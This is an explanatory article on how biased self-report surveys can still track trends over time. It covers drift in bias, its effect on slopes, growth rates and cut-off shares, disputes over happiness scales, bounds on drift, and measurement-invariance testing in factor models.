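# When a Biased Self-Report Measure Still Gives Valid Trends Over Time

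## Why a measure can be wrong in level and right in trend

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy still measures changes in weight correctly. If someone goes from 80 kilos to 77, the scale shows 82 and then 79. The difference is still three kilos because both readings contain the same error, which cancels out in the subtraction. Survey researchers use the same reasoning when they track a population through self-reports. Teenagers tend to understate their drug use and adults their weight, and no instrument can verify a happiness rating. Researchers argue that the trend is still accurate if the error is about the same every year.

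The scale can clearly be wrong in level and right in trend. Whether the same is true of a survey depends on a condition that is easy to state but hard to check.

A self-report is an answer that people give about themselves, for example about their weight, working hours or mood. The true value is the quantity that researchers want the question to measure, even if no one can observe it, as with happiness. Bias is the average gap between what respondents report and the true value. Researchers can calculate it directly when they have an outside record, which is a measurement of the same quantity that does not depend on respondents' answers, such as a weight taken at a clinic or the hours in a payroll file. Bauhoff (2011), in *Systematic self-report bias in health data*, did this for public school students in California and found that the share who were overweight was 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points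 lower in the students' own reports than in measured data.

Surveys that track change run in rounds, called waves. In a repeated cross-section, researchers put the same questions to a new sample in each wave. In a panel, as Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020) explain in *Longitudinal Surveys*, they go back to the same people. Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan study of drug use that began in 1975, combines the two designs by questioning a new sample of American school students every year and following some of the 12th graders (the final year of high school) into adulthood. A panel removes the worry that this year's respondents are different kinds of people from last year's, but Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026) point out in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys* that filling in a questionnaire once can affect how people fill it in the next time. If they repeat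 their old answers, real change looks smaller than it was.

### Noise shrinks with sample size and bias does not

Even if everyone told the truth, a sample would differ from its population by chance. This difference, called sampling noise, shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of respondents, so quadrupling the sample halves it. In *National Survey Results on Drug Use, 1975–2025* (2026), Miech, Patrick and colleagues put the margin for the share of 12th graders who have ever used cannabis at up to 2.8 points either way. A trend compares two such numbers and includes the noise of both. If the samples are independent and each has a margin of 2.8 points, the margin on the difference is about 4 points. A small change from one year to the next may therefore be only sampling noise.

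A larger sample does not reduce bias. Stepping on the faulty scale a thousand times gives a very precise figure that is still two kilos too high. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compares two Indian surveys from 2021 with the government's record of first COVID-19 vaccinations. One recruited through Facebook and had about 25,000 respondents a week; the other was a telephone poll with about 2,700. The Facebook survey overstated the vaccinated share of adults by 37 percentage points on average, and the telephone poll by 14. The 25,000 weekly answers gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of two people would. A bigger sample can even mislead readers more, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number, as Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues argue in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly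 overestimated US vaccine uptake*.

A survey can be biased because some people answer inaccurately, or because the people who do not answer differ from those who do. *How Do Response Problems Affect Survey Measurement of Trends in Drug Use?* (Pepper, 2001) considers these problems separately and gives some evidence on each. A 1988 comparison of arrestees' statements with their urine tests found that 27.9 percent falsely denied recent cocaine use, while 1.4 percent falsely claimed it. Arrestees are not typical of the population, however, and no comparable figure exists for the national surveys. To study nonresponse, a researcher recontacted residents of the Washington, D.C., area who had not taken part in the 1990 national household drug survey and offered them money and a shorter questionnaire. Nearly 40 percent responded, and they reported more drug use than the original respondents had.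 Survey staff know how many people did not respond, but not how many respondents lied.

### The argument in premises

The defence of a biased trend has this form:

1. In every wave, the average report equals the average true value plus the bias.
2. The bias is the same in every wave.
3. So the difference between the reports of two waves is the difference between the true values.

Nobody can dispute the opening premise, since it only restates the definition of bias. All the weight falls on the claim that the bias stays the same. To see how much weight, write R for the average report, T for the average true value and B for the bias, and subtract the earlier wave from the later one:

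R₂ − R₁ = (T₂ − T₁) + (B₂ − B₁)

The last bracket is drift, the change in the bias from one wave to the next. If drift is zero, the reported change equals the true change, however large the bias. If the scale reads two kilos heavy at the first weighing and three kilos heavy at the second, a person who went from 80 to 77 kilos sees 82 and then 80, a loss of two kilos instead of three. The survey's own data cannot show whether drift is zero, because any true change could produce the same reported change, given the right amount of drift.

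Pepper works through the same subtraction for yes-or-no questions, where the bias is the share of respondents who falsely say yes minus the share who falsely say no. The premise can hold even if the share of people who lie changes, as long as any rise in false denials comes with an equal rise in false claims. It is hard to think why the two would rise equally, though.

### Who relies on it

The people who run Monitoring the Future have made this argument for decades. The project's paper *When Four Months Equal a Year* says that students in many cases underreport their drug use over the past year, but presumes that trends are "likely to be largely valid" because the biases should be fairly constant. Pepper quotes the same view from the survey's 1998 report, and a blunter version from Joseph Califano, a former US health secretary, who said in 1999 that according to statisticians "you get the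 same level of dissembling every year". When the 2025 results showed a small rise in teenage heroin and cocaine use, Miech, who leads the survey, still compared self-reports across a generation, saying in the NIH's *Reported use of most drugs remains low among U.S. teens* that current levels are "leagues below what they were decades ago".

Kreuter, Barkay and colleagues (2020), in *Partnering with Facebook on a university-based rapid turn-around global survey*, advised users of their COVID-19 symptom data to concentrate on change over time, because the errors were likely to stay constant "over relatively short periods of time". The limit to short periods matters because a bias that hardly changes in a fortnight can change a lot in thirty years.

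National happiness statistics also depend on the bias staying constant, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that close to 90 percent of its members collect data on life satisfaction. Long-running opinion surveys depend on it too, including the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972. Writing about that survey in *The Laws of Studying Societal Change*, Smith (2005) gives the working rule as "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." Forecasters assume the most, because extending a trend into the future also requires the bias to stay constant in survey waves that nobody has collected yet.

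### Why the premise can fail

Smith's rule is about wording, but identical wording does not guarantee identical bias. Smith acknowledges this and adds a second law for cases where a constant question stops giving constant measurement. For example, the Townsend plan of the 1930s proposed to pay $200 a month to each couple over 65. Respondents at the time considered that very generous, but respondents today would consider it miserly.

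Pepper worries that stigma affects self-reports of drug use. Between 1975 and the late 1990s, the share of 12th graders who disapproved of occasional marijuana smoking and the share who reported using drugs were almost mirror images. Disapproval may have discouraged teenagers from using drugs or from admitting it. The survey data are consistent with both explanations, which imply very different trends in actual use. Bauhoff found that a school nutrition policy did shift the bias in students' reports of their weight. The gap between reported and measured weight changed by different amounts in schools with and without the policy, enough that an evaluation using self-reports could find an effect that didn't exist or miss one that did.

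Where researchers can check, they find that changes in bias over time differ between questions and between countries. *Height and Weight Bias*, which draws on three national surveys, reports that the error in people's stated height stayed stable while the error in their stated weight kept growing. *Validity of Self-Reports of Height and Weight among the General Adult Population* reports that the understatement of body mass index (weight relative to height) shrank in Australia between 1995 and 2008 but grew in Ireland between 1998 and 2007. A claim that bias is constant therefore needs evidence for each question, population and period. Monitoring the Future's staff follow this principle to some extent. After the survey moved from paper to screens, they continued to compare drug use with earlier years, but they do not compare attitudes and beliefs from 2022 onward with those from 2020 or before,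 because they cannot rule out that the new format changed the answers.

The bias in a self-report measure can change over time in four main ways. People's standards can shift, so that the same weight or mood gets a different answer. When a question asks people to compare the present with a fixed past year, they rely on a memory that gets older with every wave. People also get used to new circumstances, so a flat trend may mean either that a feeling really faded or that people now rate themselves more strictly. Finally, the mix of people who answer can change, which is a concern because response rates have been falling for decades, as Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025) note in *Against All Odds*.

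### Four questions a trend may have to answer

How much drift is too much depends on what someone wants from the trend. If they want to know only whether something went up or down, drift does no harm as long as it is smaller than the reported change. In the national household survey, the share of 12-to-17-year-olds who reported using an illegal drug in the past year rose from 13.1 percent in 1991 to 18.8 percent in 1997. By Pepper's reasoning, real use rose too unless the share of respondents falsely denying it fell by more than 5.7 points. How likely such a fall is depends on how many people one thinks were lying. For the 12th graders in Monitoring the Future, whose reported use rose by 13 points over the same years, Pepper calculates that the true change lay between 8 and 14.6 points if at most 5 percent of respondents misreport and if users deny more when stigma is higher. If up to 30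 percent misreport, the range runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 22.4.

A turning point is when a trend speeds up, stalls or reverses. Slow drift in a measure's bias tilts the whole trend line but usually leaves a sharp bend at the same point in time, whereas a sudden jump in the bias can look like a bend. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defend the American arm of the Facebook survey, which they and their colleagues built to detect sudden local rises in symptoms. They argue that it can do so despite its biases if these "do not change or only change slowly over time". Several teams used its data in their forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths.

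The two remaining questions are the size of the change in the original units and the growth rate, meaning the change as a percentage of the starting value. People often treat them as the same question, but a constant bias preserves the size and distorts the growth rate, while a proportional bias, one that is a fixed percentage of the true value, preserves the growth rate and distorts the size. Reported use rose by about 44 percent between 1991 and 1997 in both drug surveys, but the rise was 13 percentage points in one and 5.7 in the other. Some of that gap comes from age, since 12th graders are older than the average 12-to-17-year-old, but comparisons of students of the same age generally also show a gap in levels, though a smaller one. The matching growth rates don't prove that either survey is right, because the same drift in both would also produce them. An official deciding how many more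 treatment places to fund needs the size of the change, and the surveys differ on that by more than a factor of two.

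## Constant, proportional and drifting bias

Constant bias and proportional bias are special cases of one equation. Let T(t) be the average true value in wave t and R(t) the average report. Then

R(t) = a(t) + b(t) × T(t)

The term a(t) is an amount that respondents add to the true value, whatever its size, or subtract from it if a is negative. The term b(t) is a multiplier, so b = 1.2 turns every true hour into 1.2 reported hours. Together they define the reporting function, the rule by which people turn a true value into an answer. A straight line is a simplification, but it has some support. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave about 3,350 people questions that everyone should answer the same way, such as how dark a circle is. Apart from random error, each person's answers were close to a shifted and stretched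 version of everyone else's. But the study compared people with one another, and a trend requires a and b to stay constant from wave to wave.

In these terms the bias is B = a + (b − 1) × T. It is constant if b equals 1 and a never changes, and proportional if a is 0 and b never changes. A proportional bias grows with the true value, so it drifts in hours even though it is a steady percentage of the true value.

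Suppose people really work an average of 30 hours a week in the first wave of a survey, 32 in the second and 34 in the third, and that they always report too many. The table shows what they would report under three kinds of bias.

| Series | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Change per wave | Growth, wave 1 to wave 3 | Correct for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hours | 30 | 32 | 34 | 2 | 13.3% | |
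| Constant bias (5 hours too many) | 35 | 37 | 39 | 2 | 11.4% | direction, turning points, size of change |
| Proportional bias (20% too many) | 36 | 38.4 | 40.8 | 2.4 | 13.3% | direction, turning points, growth rate |
| Drifting bias (5, then 6, then 7 too many) | 35 | 38 | 41 | 3 | 17.1% | direction, turning points |

All the reported series rise, as true hours do, and none has a bend that true hours lack. The constant series shows the two-hour steps correctly but understates percentage growth, because the five extra hours inflate the starting value. A four-hour increase is 11.4 percent of the reported 35 hours but 13.3 percent of the true 30. The proportional series shows the correct growth rate but overstates the steps. The drifting series overstates both.

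An unchanging reporting function can also distort both absolute changes and percentage growth. If people add 10 hours to 0.8 of their true hours, they report true values of 30, 32 and 34 hours as 34, 35.6 and 37.2. Each step is then 1.6 hours instead of 2, and total growth is 9.4 percent instead of 13.3 percent. But any fixed a and b preserve the direction of change and the turning points, as long as b is positive.

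There is no such guarantee when bias drifts. The distortion in the table's drifting series is mild because the true trend is simple. Suppose true hours had instead gone from 30 to 32 and then back to 31.5. With the same drift, the reports would be 35, 38 and 38.5. They would change slope at the right wave, but they would show a slower rise where hours actually fell. Drift in the other direction can be worse. If the overstatement shrank by 3 hours a wave, the real rise of 2 hours a wave would appear as a fall of 1 hour.

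### The observed slope is the true slope plus the drift

The usual way to get a trend out of several waves is to fit a straight line by least squares. The slope of that line is a weighted sum of the values, with weights that depend only on the dates of the waves. For three evenly spaced waves the weights are −½, 0 and ½. Since each report is a true value plus a bias, the slope of the reports is the slope of the true values plus the slope of the bias:

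observed slope = true slope + drift per wave

In the table, that gives 2 + 0 for the constant series, 2 + 0.4 for the proportional series and 2 + 1 for the drifting series.

It helps to see where the drift comes from. Between two waves, the average report changes by

R₂ − R₁ = (a₂ − a₁) + b₂ × (T₂ − T₁) + (b₂ − b₁) × T₁

The last term, which is easy to overlook, applies the change in the multiplier to the whole true value, not just to the change in that value. If true hours stayed at 30 and b rose from 1.20 to 1.22, the average report would still rise from 36 to 36.6.

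Researchers cannot separate a change in true values from a change in bias using the reports alone. A survey would collect reports of 35, 38 and 41 hours if true hours started at 30 and rose by 3 a wave while the bias stayed at 5, or if true hours stayed at 30 while the bias rose from 5 to 8 to 11.

Standard errors do not show drift, just as they do not show the bias in a single wave. Suppose 1,600 people answer in each wave and their reported hours have a standard deviation of 12. The standard error of each average is then 0.3 hours, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the slope of the drifting series runs from about 2.6 to 3.4, which excludes the true slope of 2. With 160,000 people per wave, the interval narrows to 2.96 to 3.04. A good linear fit does not rule out drift either, since the drifting series lies on a perfectly straight line.

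Drift causes larger errors in forecasts. Someone who extends the drifting series ten waves past the last one predicts 71 hours (41 plus ten times 3), but true hours will be 54 if they keep rising at the same pace. Of the 17-hour gap, 7 hours were already there in the last wave and the other 10 come from ten more waves of drift. Correcting the starting point removes only the first 7. A forecaster who learns from payroll files that the last true value was 34, and then adds 3 hours a wave, still predicts 64. The error from drift grows with every wave ahead, while a constant bias of 5 hours stays at 5. If the drift stops after the last wave, the forecast of 71 will also be wrong about the survey's own results, because reports will then rise by 2 hours a wave and reach 61.

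### When answers fall into categories

Many surveys offer categories instead of asking for a number of hours, or report the share of people above a threshold. Trends in these results can be misleading even if no one's way of answering has changed.

Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and everyone whose value is above a fixed cut-off answers yes. If the average rises by 0.3, the share answering yes goes from 50 to 62 percent when the cut-off is at the old average, and from 16 to 24 percent when it is one standard deviation above the old average. The same change produces a rise of 12 or 8 percentage points, and a growth rate of about a quarter or about a half, depending on the cut-off.

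A cut-off also distorts turning points. If the average rises by 0.3 standard deviations per wave and the cut-off starts one standard deviation above it, the percentage of people above the cut-off goes 16, 24, 34, 46, 58, 69, 79. This trend seems to speed up and then slow down, but the average rises at a constant rate.

A constant bias in a quantity can also become a drifting bias in the share of people above a cut-off. In *Systematic self-report bias in health data*, for example, Bauhoff counted students as overweight if their body mass index was above a cut-off for their age and sex. In the normal example, suppose everyone understates the quantity by 0.2 standard deviations in every wave, and the cut-off is one standard deviation above the initial average. The reported share is then 11.5 percent when the true share is 15.9 percent. After the average rises by 0.3 standard deviations, the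 reported share is 18.4 percent and the true share is 24.2 percent. The gap grows from 4.4 to 5.8 percentage points because more people are now close enough to the cut-off for the same understatement to move them below it.

The direction of the trend, at least, will be correct as long as the spread of the distribution stays the same. If the spread changes, even the direction can be wrong. For example, if the average falls by 0.1 while the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2, the share above the higher cut-off rises from 16 to 18 percent, so the survey shows an increase even though the average fell.

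### Can a different scale reverse the trend?

Changes in spread are central to a dispute about happiness surveys. The General Social Survey asks Americans whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Researchers often code the answers 3, 2 and 1 and take the average. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, object that the answers give only an order. Codes of 10, 2 and 1 would preserve that order just as well, and could reverse which of two years has the higher average. One group has the higher average on every such scale only under conditions so strong that, in Bond and Lang's view, real data will hardly ever meet them.

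Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution. The shares in the three categories are then enough to work out each group's average and standard deviation, once the two cut-offs have been fixed at 0 and 1. If the standard deviations are exactly equal, the happier group stays ahead under every order-preserving change of scale. If they differ at all, some change of scale puts it behind. Bond and Lang use an exponential one, replacing happiness h by e to the power c × h, which stretches out the top of the scale. A negative c stretches the bottom instead. For a positive c the new average is

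exp(c × average + c² × variance ÷ 2)

so a group with a larger variance gains more from the stretching. Suppose average happiness rises from 0 in one year to 0.1 in the next while the variance falls from 1.2 to 1. At c = 1 the two years come out equal, at exp(0.6). For any larger c, happiness has fallen.

In a separate appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, Bond and Lang (2018) reworked nine well-known findings and rejected equal spreads in every case. One of the nine was the Easterlin paradox, the finding that happiness does not rise over time as a country gets richer. In the American data for 1973 to 2006, average happiness fell slightly as income per person rose, and its spread fell too. The negative relation disappears at c = −0.68 and becomes positive and statistically significant at c = −2.25. For comparison, a c of −2.10 would make happiness about as skewed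 as American incomes. Bond and Lang argue that it would be hard to call such a shape less valid than the bell curve.

Other results changed more easily with the assumed distribution of happiness. If that distribution is normal, one extra percentage point of unemployment in Europe lowers happiness as much as 1.73 extra points of inflation. If the top of the scale is stretched slightly (c = 0.375), a point of either lowers happiness equally. In a ranking of 59 countries, Nigeria was the happiest at one end of the range of assumptions tested and the unhappiest at the other.

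Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that a reversal takes a particular pattern in the data and often a very odd scale. With three categories the change in average happiness is

(top gap × change in the share very happy) − (bottom gap × change in the share not too happy)

where the gaps are the distances between neighbouring categories. As American incomes rose, both of these shares fell, the "very happy" share by about twice as much, which is why the average dropped on evenly spaced codes. To turn the drop into a rise, the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" has to be more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". If both shares had moved in directions that point to the same answer, no recoding could have changed the sign.

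Kaiser and Vendrik concede that a ratio of 2.11 may be plausible. But no choice of codes makes the rise statistically significant, even one that scores "pretty happy" and "very happy" the same. The original fall wasn't significant either, so the safest reading is that these data show no clear trend. Bond and Lang could find a significant rise only because their method also lets happiness change within a category. For example, the "very happy" might become less intensely happy. Nobody observes such changes, and Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that depend on them highly speculative.

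On longer scales the required shapes become hard to believe. On an 11-point scale from 0 to 10, an exponential change with c = 1 makes the step from 9 to 10 more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, gives a reason to expect even steps. People who answer a survey want to be understood but can't consult each other about what a 7 means, so each of them picks the reading that others are most likely to pick, and equal steps, as on a ruler, are the obvious choice. Plant also warns against the common argument that differences in how individuals use the scale cancel out in a large sample. They may, but if the average respondent uses wider steps at the top than at the bottom, a larger sample will not make the steps even.

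The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025), which asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then drag the points of the scale along a line until the distances matched what they had meant. Its index of unevenness is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. The average was 0.17, about a third of respondents chose exactly equal steps, and very few scored above 0.5. Three other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their height in centimetres, mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17.

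Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. If any order-preserving scale is allowed, about 60 percent of the estimates can change sign. Under scales as uneven as those people seem to use, 25 percent can, and almost none of those are main results that were originally statistically significant. The direction of an estimate is therefore fairly robust, but its size is not. In one American dataset, unemployment lowers life evaluation by as much as a fall of 1.65 in the logarithm of income, which implies that making up for it would take about $226,000 a year at the median income. At an index of 0.20, the 1.65 could be anywhere from 1.49 to 1.91, and the compensation from about $187,000 to $312,000.

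The replies are convincing about the sign of a well-measured difference, at least on scales with many points. They matter less for trends than they seem to, because they support assumptions about the shape of the reporting function but don't show that it is stable over time. Kaiser and Vendrik assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way at all times, and Kaiser and Lepinteur treat comparability over time as a separate concern.

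Bond and Lang tested whether the cut-offs between answer categories stay constant over time. A question with three categories gives too little information for this test, but the Eurobarometer, a long-running European opinion survey, asks about life satisfaction with four categories and therefore has three cut-offs. They fixed two of them, let the third vary from year to year within each country, and compared this model with one in which the third was also constant. The constant model fitted so much worse that they rejected it. The test assumes that life satisfaction follows a normal distribution or a simple stretching of one, so a wrong shape could also produce the rejection. With samples this large, the test can also detect shifts too small to matter, and it doesn't show how much of the trend is drift.

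### Putting a limit on drift

If nobody can show that drift is zero, researchers can at least work out how much of it their conclusion would survive. They choose the largest drift per wave that they find believable, call it D, and report a range for the true slope instead of a single figure:

observed slope − D ≤ true slope ≤ observed slope + D

They also report the break point, which is the drift at which the conclusion fails. If the conclusion is that something is rising, the break point is the observed slope.

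For the drifting series in the table, which has an observed slope of 3, a D of 1 hour gives a true slope between 2 and 4 hours a wave. This range just includes the real value of 2. A D of half an hour gives a range of 2.5 to 3.5, which excludes the real value because the actual drift was larger than the researcher allowed for. The conclusion that hours are rising holds for drifts below 3 hours a wave, and the conclusion that they are rising by at least 2 holds for drifts up to 1. For the constant series, a D of 1 turns a correct slope of 2 into a range from 1 to 3, because the researcher doesn't know that the bias was constant.

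Knowing the direction of drift narrows the range considerably. If the researcher has reason to think that people exaggerate their hours more with every wave, the range for the true slope shrinks to between 2 and 3. Sampling error widens the range. With 1,600 people per wave, the original range of 2 to 4 becomes about 1.6 to 4.4. Interviewing more people brings it back towards 2 to 4 but cannot narrow it further.

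Charles Manski and John Pepper (2018) dealt with a closely related problem in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, a study of American laws on carrying guns. The standard method compares a state that passed such a law with one that did not, and assumes that crime in the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption plays the same role as constant bias. Manski and Pepper instead assumed that, without the law, the gap between the states could have changed by up to a stated amount, and they reported the results for various amounts.

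Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, add a way of choosing the limit. Any divergence between the two groups before a policy begins cannot be an effect of the policy, so it suggests how far the groups drift apart on their own. Rambachan and Roth assume that the later divergence is at most some multiple of the largest earlier one, and they raise the multiple until the conclusion no longer holds.

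A survey researcher can do the same with years for which an outside record exists. Suppose payroll files cover the first two waves of the drifting series and show that the bias grew from 5 hours to 6. Reported hours then rose by 3 between the second and third waves. If the bias again changed by at most 1 hour, in either direction, true hours rose by between 2 and 4. The bias would have to have grown three times as much as before to account for the whole reported rise. Rambachan and Roth also consider a limit on how much the drift can change from one step to the next. If it can change by at most half an hour, the bias grew by between 0.5 and 1.5 hours, and true hours rose by between 1.5 and 2.5. This range is narrower and has the true figure in the middle because it uses the direction of the earlier drift as well as its size.

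Kaiser and Lepinteur's limits on scale unevenness follow the same logic. Each limit gives a range of possible estimates, and the break point is the degree of unevenness at which the estimate's sign flips.

If the bias can move by D in every wave, always in the same direction, a survey with twenty waves leaves the same range of possible slopes as a survey with three. Longer series narrow that range only if the bias itself is limited. For example, if people always overstate their hours by between 0 and 10, changes in the bias can add or remove at most 10 hours over the whole period. The slope is then uncertain by up to 5 hours a wave across two steps, but only half an hour a wave across twenty. For yes-or-no questions, such a limit is often easier to defend than a limit on drift. Pepper's limits on the share of students who misreport are an example.

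A researcher who wants a firm conclusion can pick a small D. The break point partly addresses this problem, because it doesn't depend on D and readers can compare it with the drift they think likely. For the rise in teenage drug use between 1991 and 1997, the break point is an upward drift of 0.95 percentage points a year in the national household survey and about 2.2 points a year among the 12th graders in Monitoring the Future. Someone who thinks falling stigma could make teenagers candid enough to raise reported use by one point a year, but probably not by two, should doubt the increase in the household survey and accept the one in Monitoring the Future.

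## Testing whether a questionnaire works the same way over time

Asking several questions about the same thing can reveal some of the drift that a single question would miss. If a survey asks about mood in three ways, and answers to two of the questions stay flat while answers to the third climb, something besides mood has probably affected the third. Psychologists have built a formal test on this idea, which checks for measurement invariance, meaning that a set of questions relates to the underlying quantity in the same way in every wave.

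### The factor model

The test uses the factor model, which splits each answer into parts:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying quantity + error

Suppose a survey measures mood by asking people to rate from 0 to 10 how cheerful, calm and interested in things they felt last week. Mood itself has no natural unit, so researchers choose one, usually by giving mood an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first wave.

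The intercept is the typical answer of someone whose mood is at 0. The loading is how many points the answer rises when mood rises by one unit. The error, which averages out to zero, covers whatever else affects one person's answer to one question, such as a noisy neighbour who makes someone less calm without changing their general mood.

| Question | Intercept | Loading | Typical answer at mood 0 | Typical answer at mood +1 |
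|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Calm | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Interested | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Average of the three | 6.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Each question now has its own version of the reporting function, with the intercept replacing a and the loading replacing b.

Researchers can't observe mood directly, but they can work out the loadings from how the answers vary together. If the model is right, the covariance of two answers (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) equals the product of their loadings. In the example, the covariance is 1.5 for cheerful and calm, 0.75 for cheerful and interested, and 0.5 for calm and interested. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 2.25, and the square root of that, 1.5, is the loading for cheerful. This calculation uses only the answers, so "mood" in the model is whatever makes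 the three answers move together, which may or may not be the true value the researchers had in mind.

### Four levels of invariance

Invariance comes in levels, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

| Level | What has to be the same in every wave | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which underlying quantity | Only whether the questions still belong together |
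| Metric | Also the loadings | The spread of mood, and how closely mood goes with something else, such as income |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average mood |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The spread of raw scores, and the share of people above a cut-off |

A valid trend in averages therefore requires equal loadings and equal intercepts. Suppose the loading for cheerful rises from 1.5 to 2 between two waves while the intercept stays at 6. Someone at mood 0 gives the same answer, but someone at +1 now says 8 instead of 7.5, and someone at −1 says 4 instead of 4.5. If average mood falls from 0 to −0.5, the average answer drops by a full point, of which only 0.75 comes from the fall in mood. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, recommend splitting the observed change in each question into a part due to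 the underlying quantity and a part due to response shift, a change in the meaning of a person's self-rating.

Suppose nobody's mood changes, but people come to expect less of the word "calm", and the intercept for that question rises by 0.6. The average answer to that question goes from 5.5 to 6.1, while the averages for the other two stay at 6.0 and 6.5, so the three-question average rises from 6.0 to 6.2. Someone who plots only the three-question average would wrongly conclude that mood rose by 0.2.

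Strict invariance matters when health surveys report the percentage of people who score above a cut-off. If answers become noisier, the scores spread out, and that percentage can change even if the average doesn't.

### How the test works

Researchers fit the model to both waves at once, first with loadings and intercepts free to differ between waves, then with equal loadings, then with equal loadings and intercepts. The models are nested, meaning that each is a restricted version of the one before. A restriction can only worsen the fit or leave it unchanged, and researchers test how much worse it gets. In a panel, they also let one person's errors on the same question correlate across waves, since someone who always finds it hard to feel calm will say so in both waves. In a repeated cross-section, they treat the waves as separate groups.

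With the shifted "calm" question, the averages changed by 0, 0.6 and 0. If the intercepts stayed equal over time, a single change in mood has to explain all three. If the three questions are equally noisy, the best-fitting change is a rise in mood of about 0.17, which would have moved the answers by 0.26, 0.17 and 0.09. These match the observed changes poorly, so researchers with a reasonably large sample would reject equal intercepts.

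The oldest measure of fit is the chi-square test, which tests whether the gap between the model and the data is bigger than chance would produce. In a very large sample it rejects almost any restriction, even one that is only trivially wrong. Many researchers therefore also use the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model with one in which the answers are unrelated. Verdam and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that a difference in CFI of more than 0.01 is evidence against the restricted model. *Dimensionality of the Chinese CES-D*, a study of a depression questionnaire, adds a limit of 0.015 on the change in the RMSEA, an index that measures misfit while allowing for the model's complexity. The questionnaire passed at all levels over six months.

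These cut-offs aren't in the units of the trend, so a CFI change of 0.012 doesn't show how many points the trend is off. A failure on one question out of twenty may hardly matter, because an intercept shift of 0.6 on that question would move the average by only 0.03. Verdam and colleagues suggest estimating the change in the underlying quantity with and without the restrictions and comparing the two estimates, which is more useful to a reader than a pass or a fail.

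When a question has only a few answer categories, researchers first need to test whether the cut-offs between categories are the same in every wave, as Bond and Lang did for life satisfaction. For scales with many points, they usually skip this step and treat the answers as ordinary numbers.

### When some questions fail

If the test fails, researchers can still continue the analysis under partial invariance. They let the parameters of the failing questions differ between waves and use the remaining questions to link the waves. In the mood example, they would let the intercept for "calm" differ, and the other two questions would then correctly show no change in mood.

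But another explanation fits the same answers equally well. Mood might have risen by 0.6, with only "calm" tracking it properly, while the intercepts for "cheerful" and "interested" fell by 0.9 and 0.3 and exactly hid the improvement. Researchers prefer the first explanation because it involves one drifting question instead of two. That is reasonable if most questions are stable and only a few drift, but the data can't show that this is so.

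Finding the failing questions also takes judgement. The usual procedure frees one parameter at a time and keeps the change that improves the fit most. Verdam and colleagues give the example of an invented health questionnaire in which freeing the intercept for "family relations" or the one for "friendships" would improve the fit equally, and freeing either makes freeing the other unnecessary. They advise trying several sequences to see which shifts recur. Pokropek, Davidov and Schmidt (2019) ran a large simulation because applied researchers still did not know when partial invariance and related approaches allow valid comparisons.

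### Two applications

The test can find problems that make little difference to the estimated change over time. Nolte, Mierke and colleagues (2016), in *On the validity of measuring change over time in routine clinical assessment*, studied 1,188 psychosomatic inpatients, people in hospital with closely linked mental and physical complaints. The patients filled in the ICD-10 Symptom Rating, a questionnaire about psychological symptoms, at admission and at discharge, on average 24 days later. When the researchers forced all the model's parameters to be equal at both times, the fit became significantly worse. They then went through the questions and made four adjustments to the model. Only one affected the comparison of averages, and it did not change the estimated improvement by much. They concluded that clinics can keep using the questionnaire to measure how patients do.

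Fried et al. (2016), in *Measuring depression over time . . . Or not?*, examined four common depression scales in two large studies with 3,509 participants in total. Patients filled in one scale themselves, and clinicians filled in the other three. The interval between assessments ranged from six weeks to two years, and depression fell overall in both studies. None of the scales came close to measuring a single thing, or to measuring it in the same way throughout. Each scale reflected at least three underlying quantities, and its structure changed over time, usually becoming simpler as patients got better. As the total scores fell, they also spread out more, and answers to different questions were more closely correlated.

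One plausible cause of the failure, which doesn't depend on how patients interpret the questions, is that treatment studies usually admit only people who are already quite depressed. At the start everyone scores high, so scores vary little between people and the answers correlate weakly. A few months later some have recovered and others have not, so scores vary more and the answers correlate more strongly. Fried et al. list this restriction of range among the possible causes, together with response shift and regression to the mean, the tendency of people who enter a study at an unusually bad moment to score better next time anyway. The clinicians' scales failed too, which is hard to explain if the only problem is that patients changed their standards.

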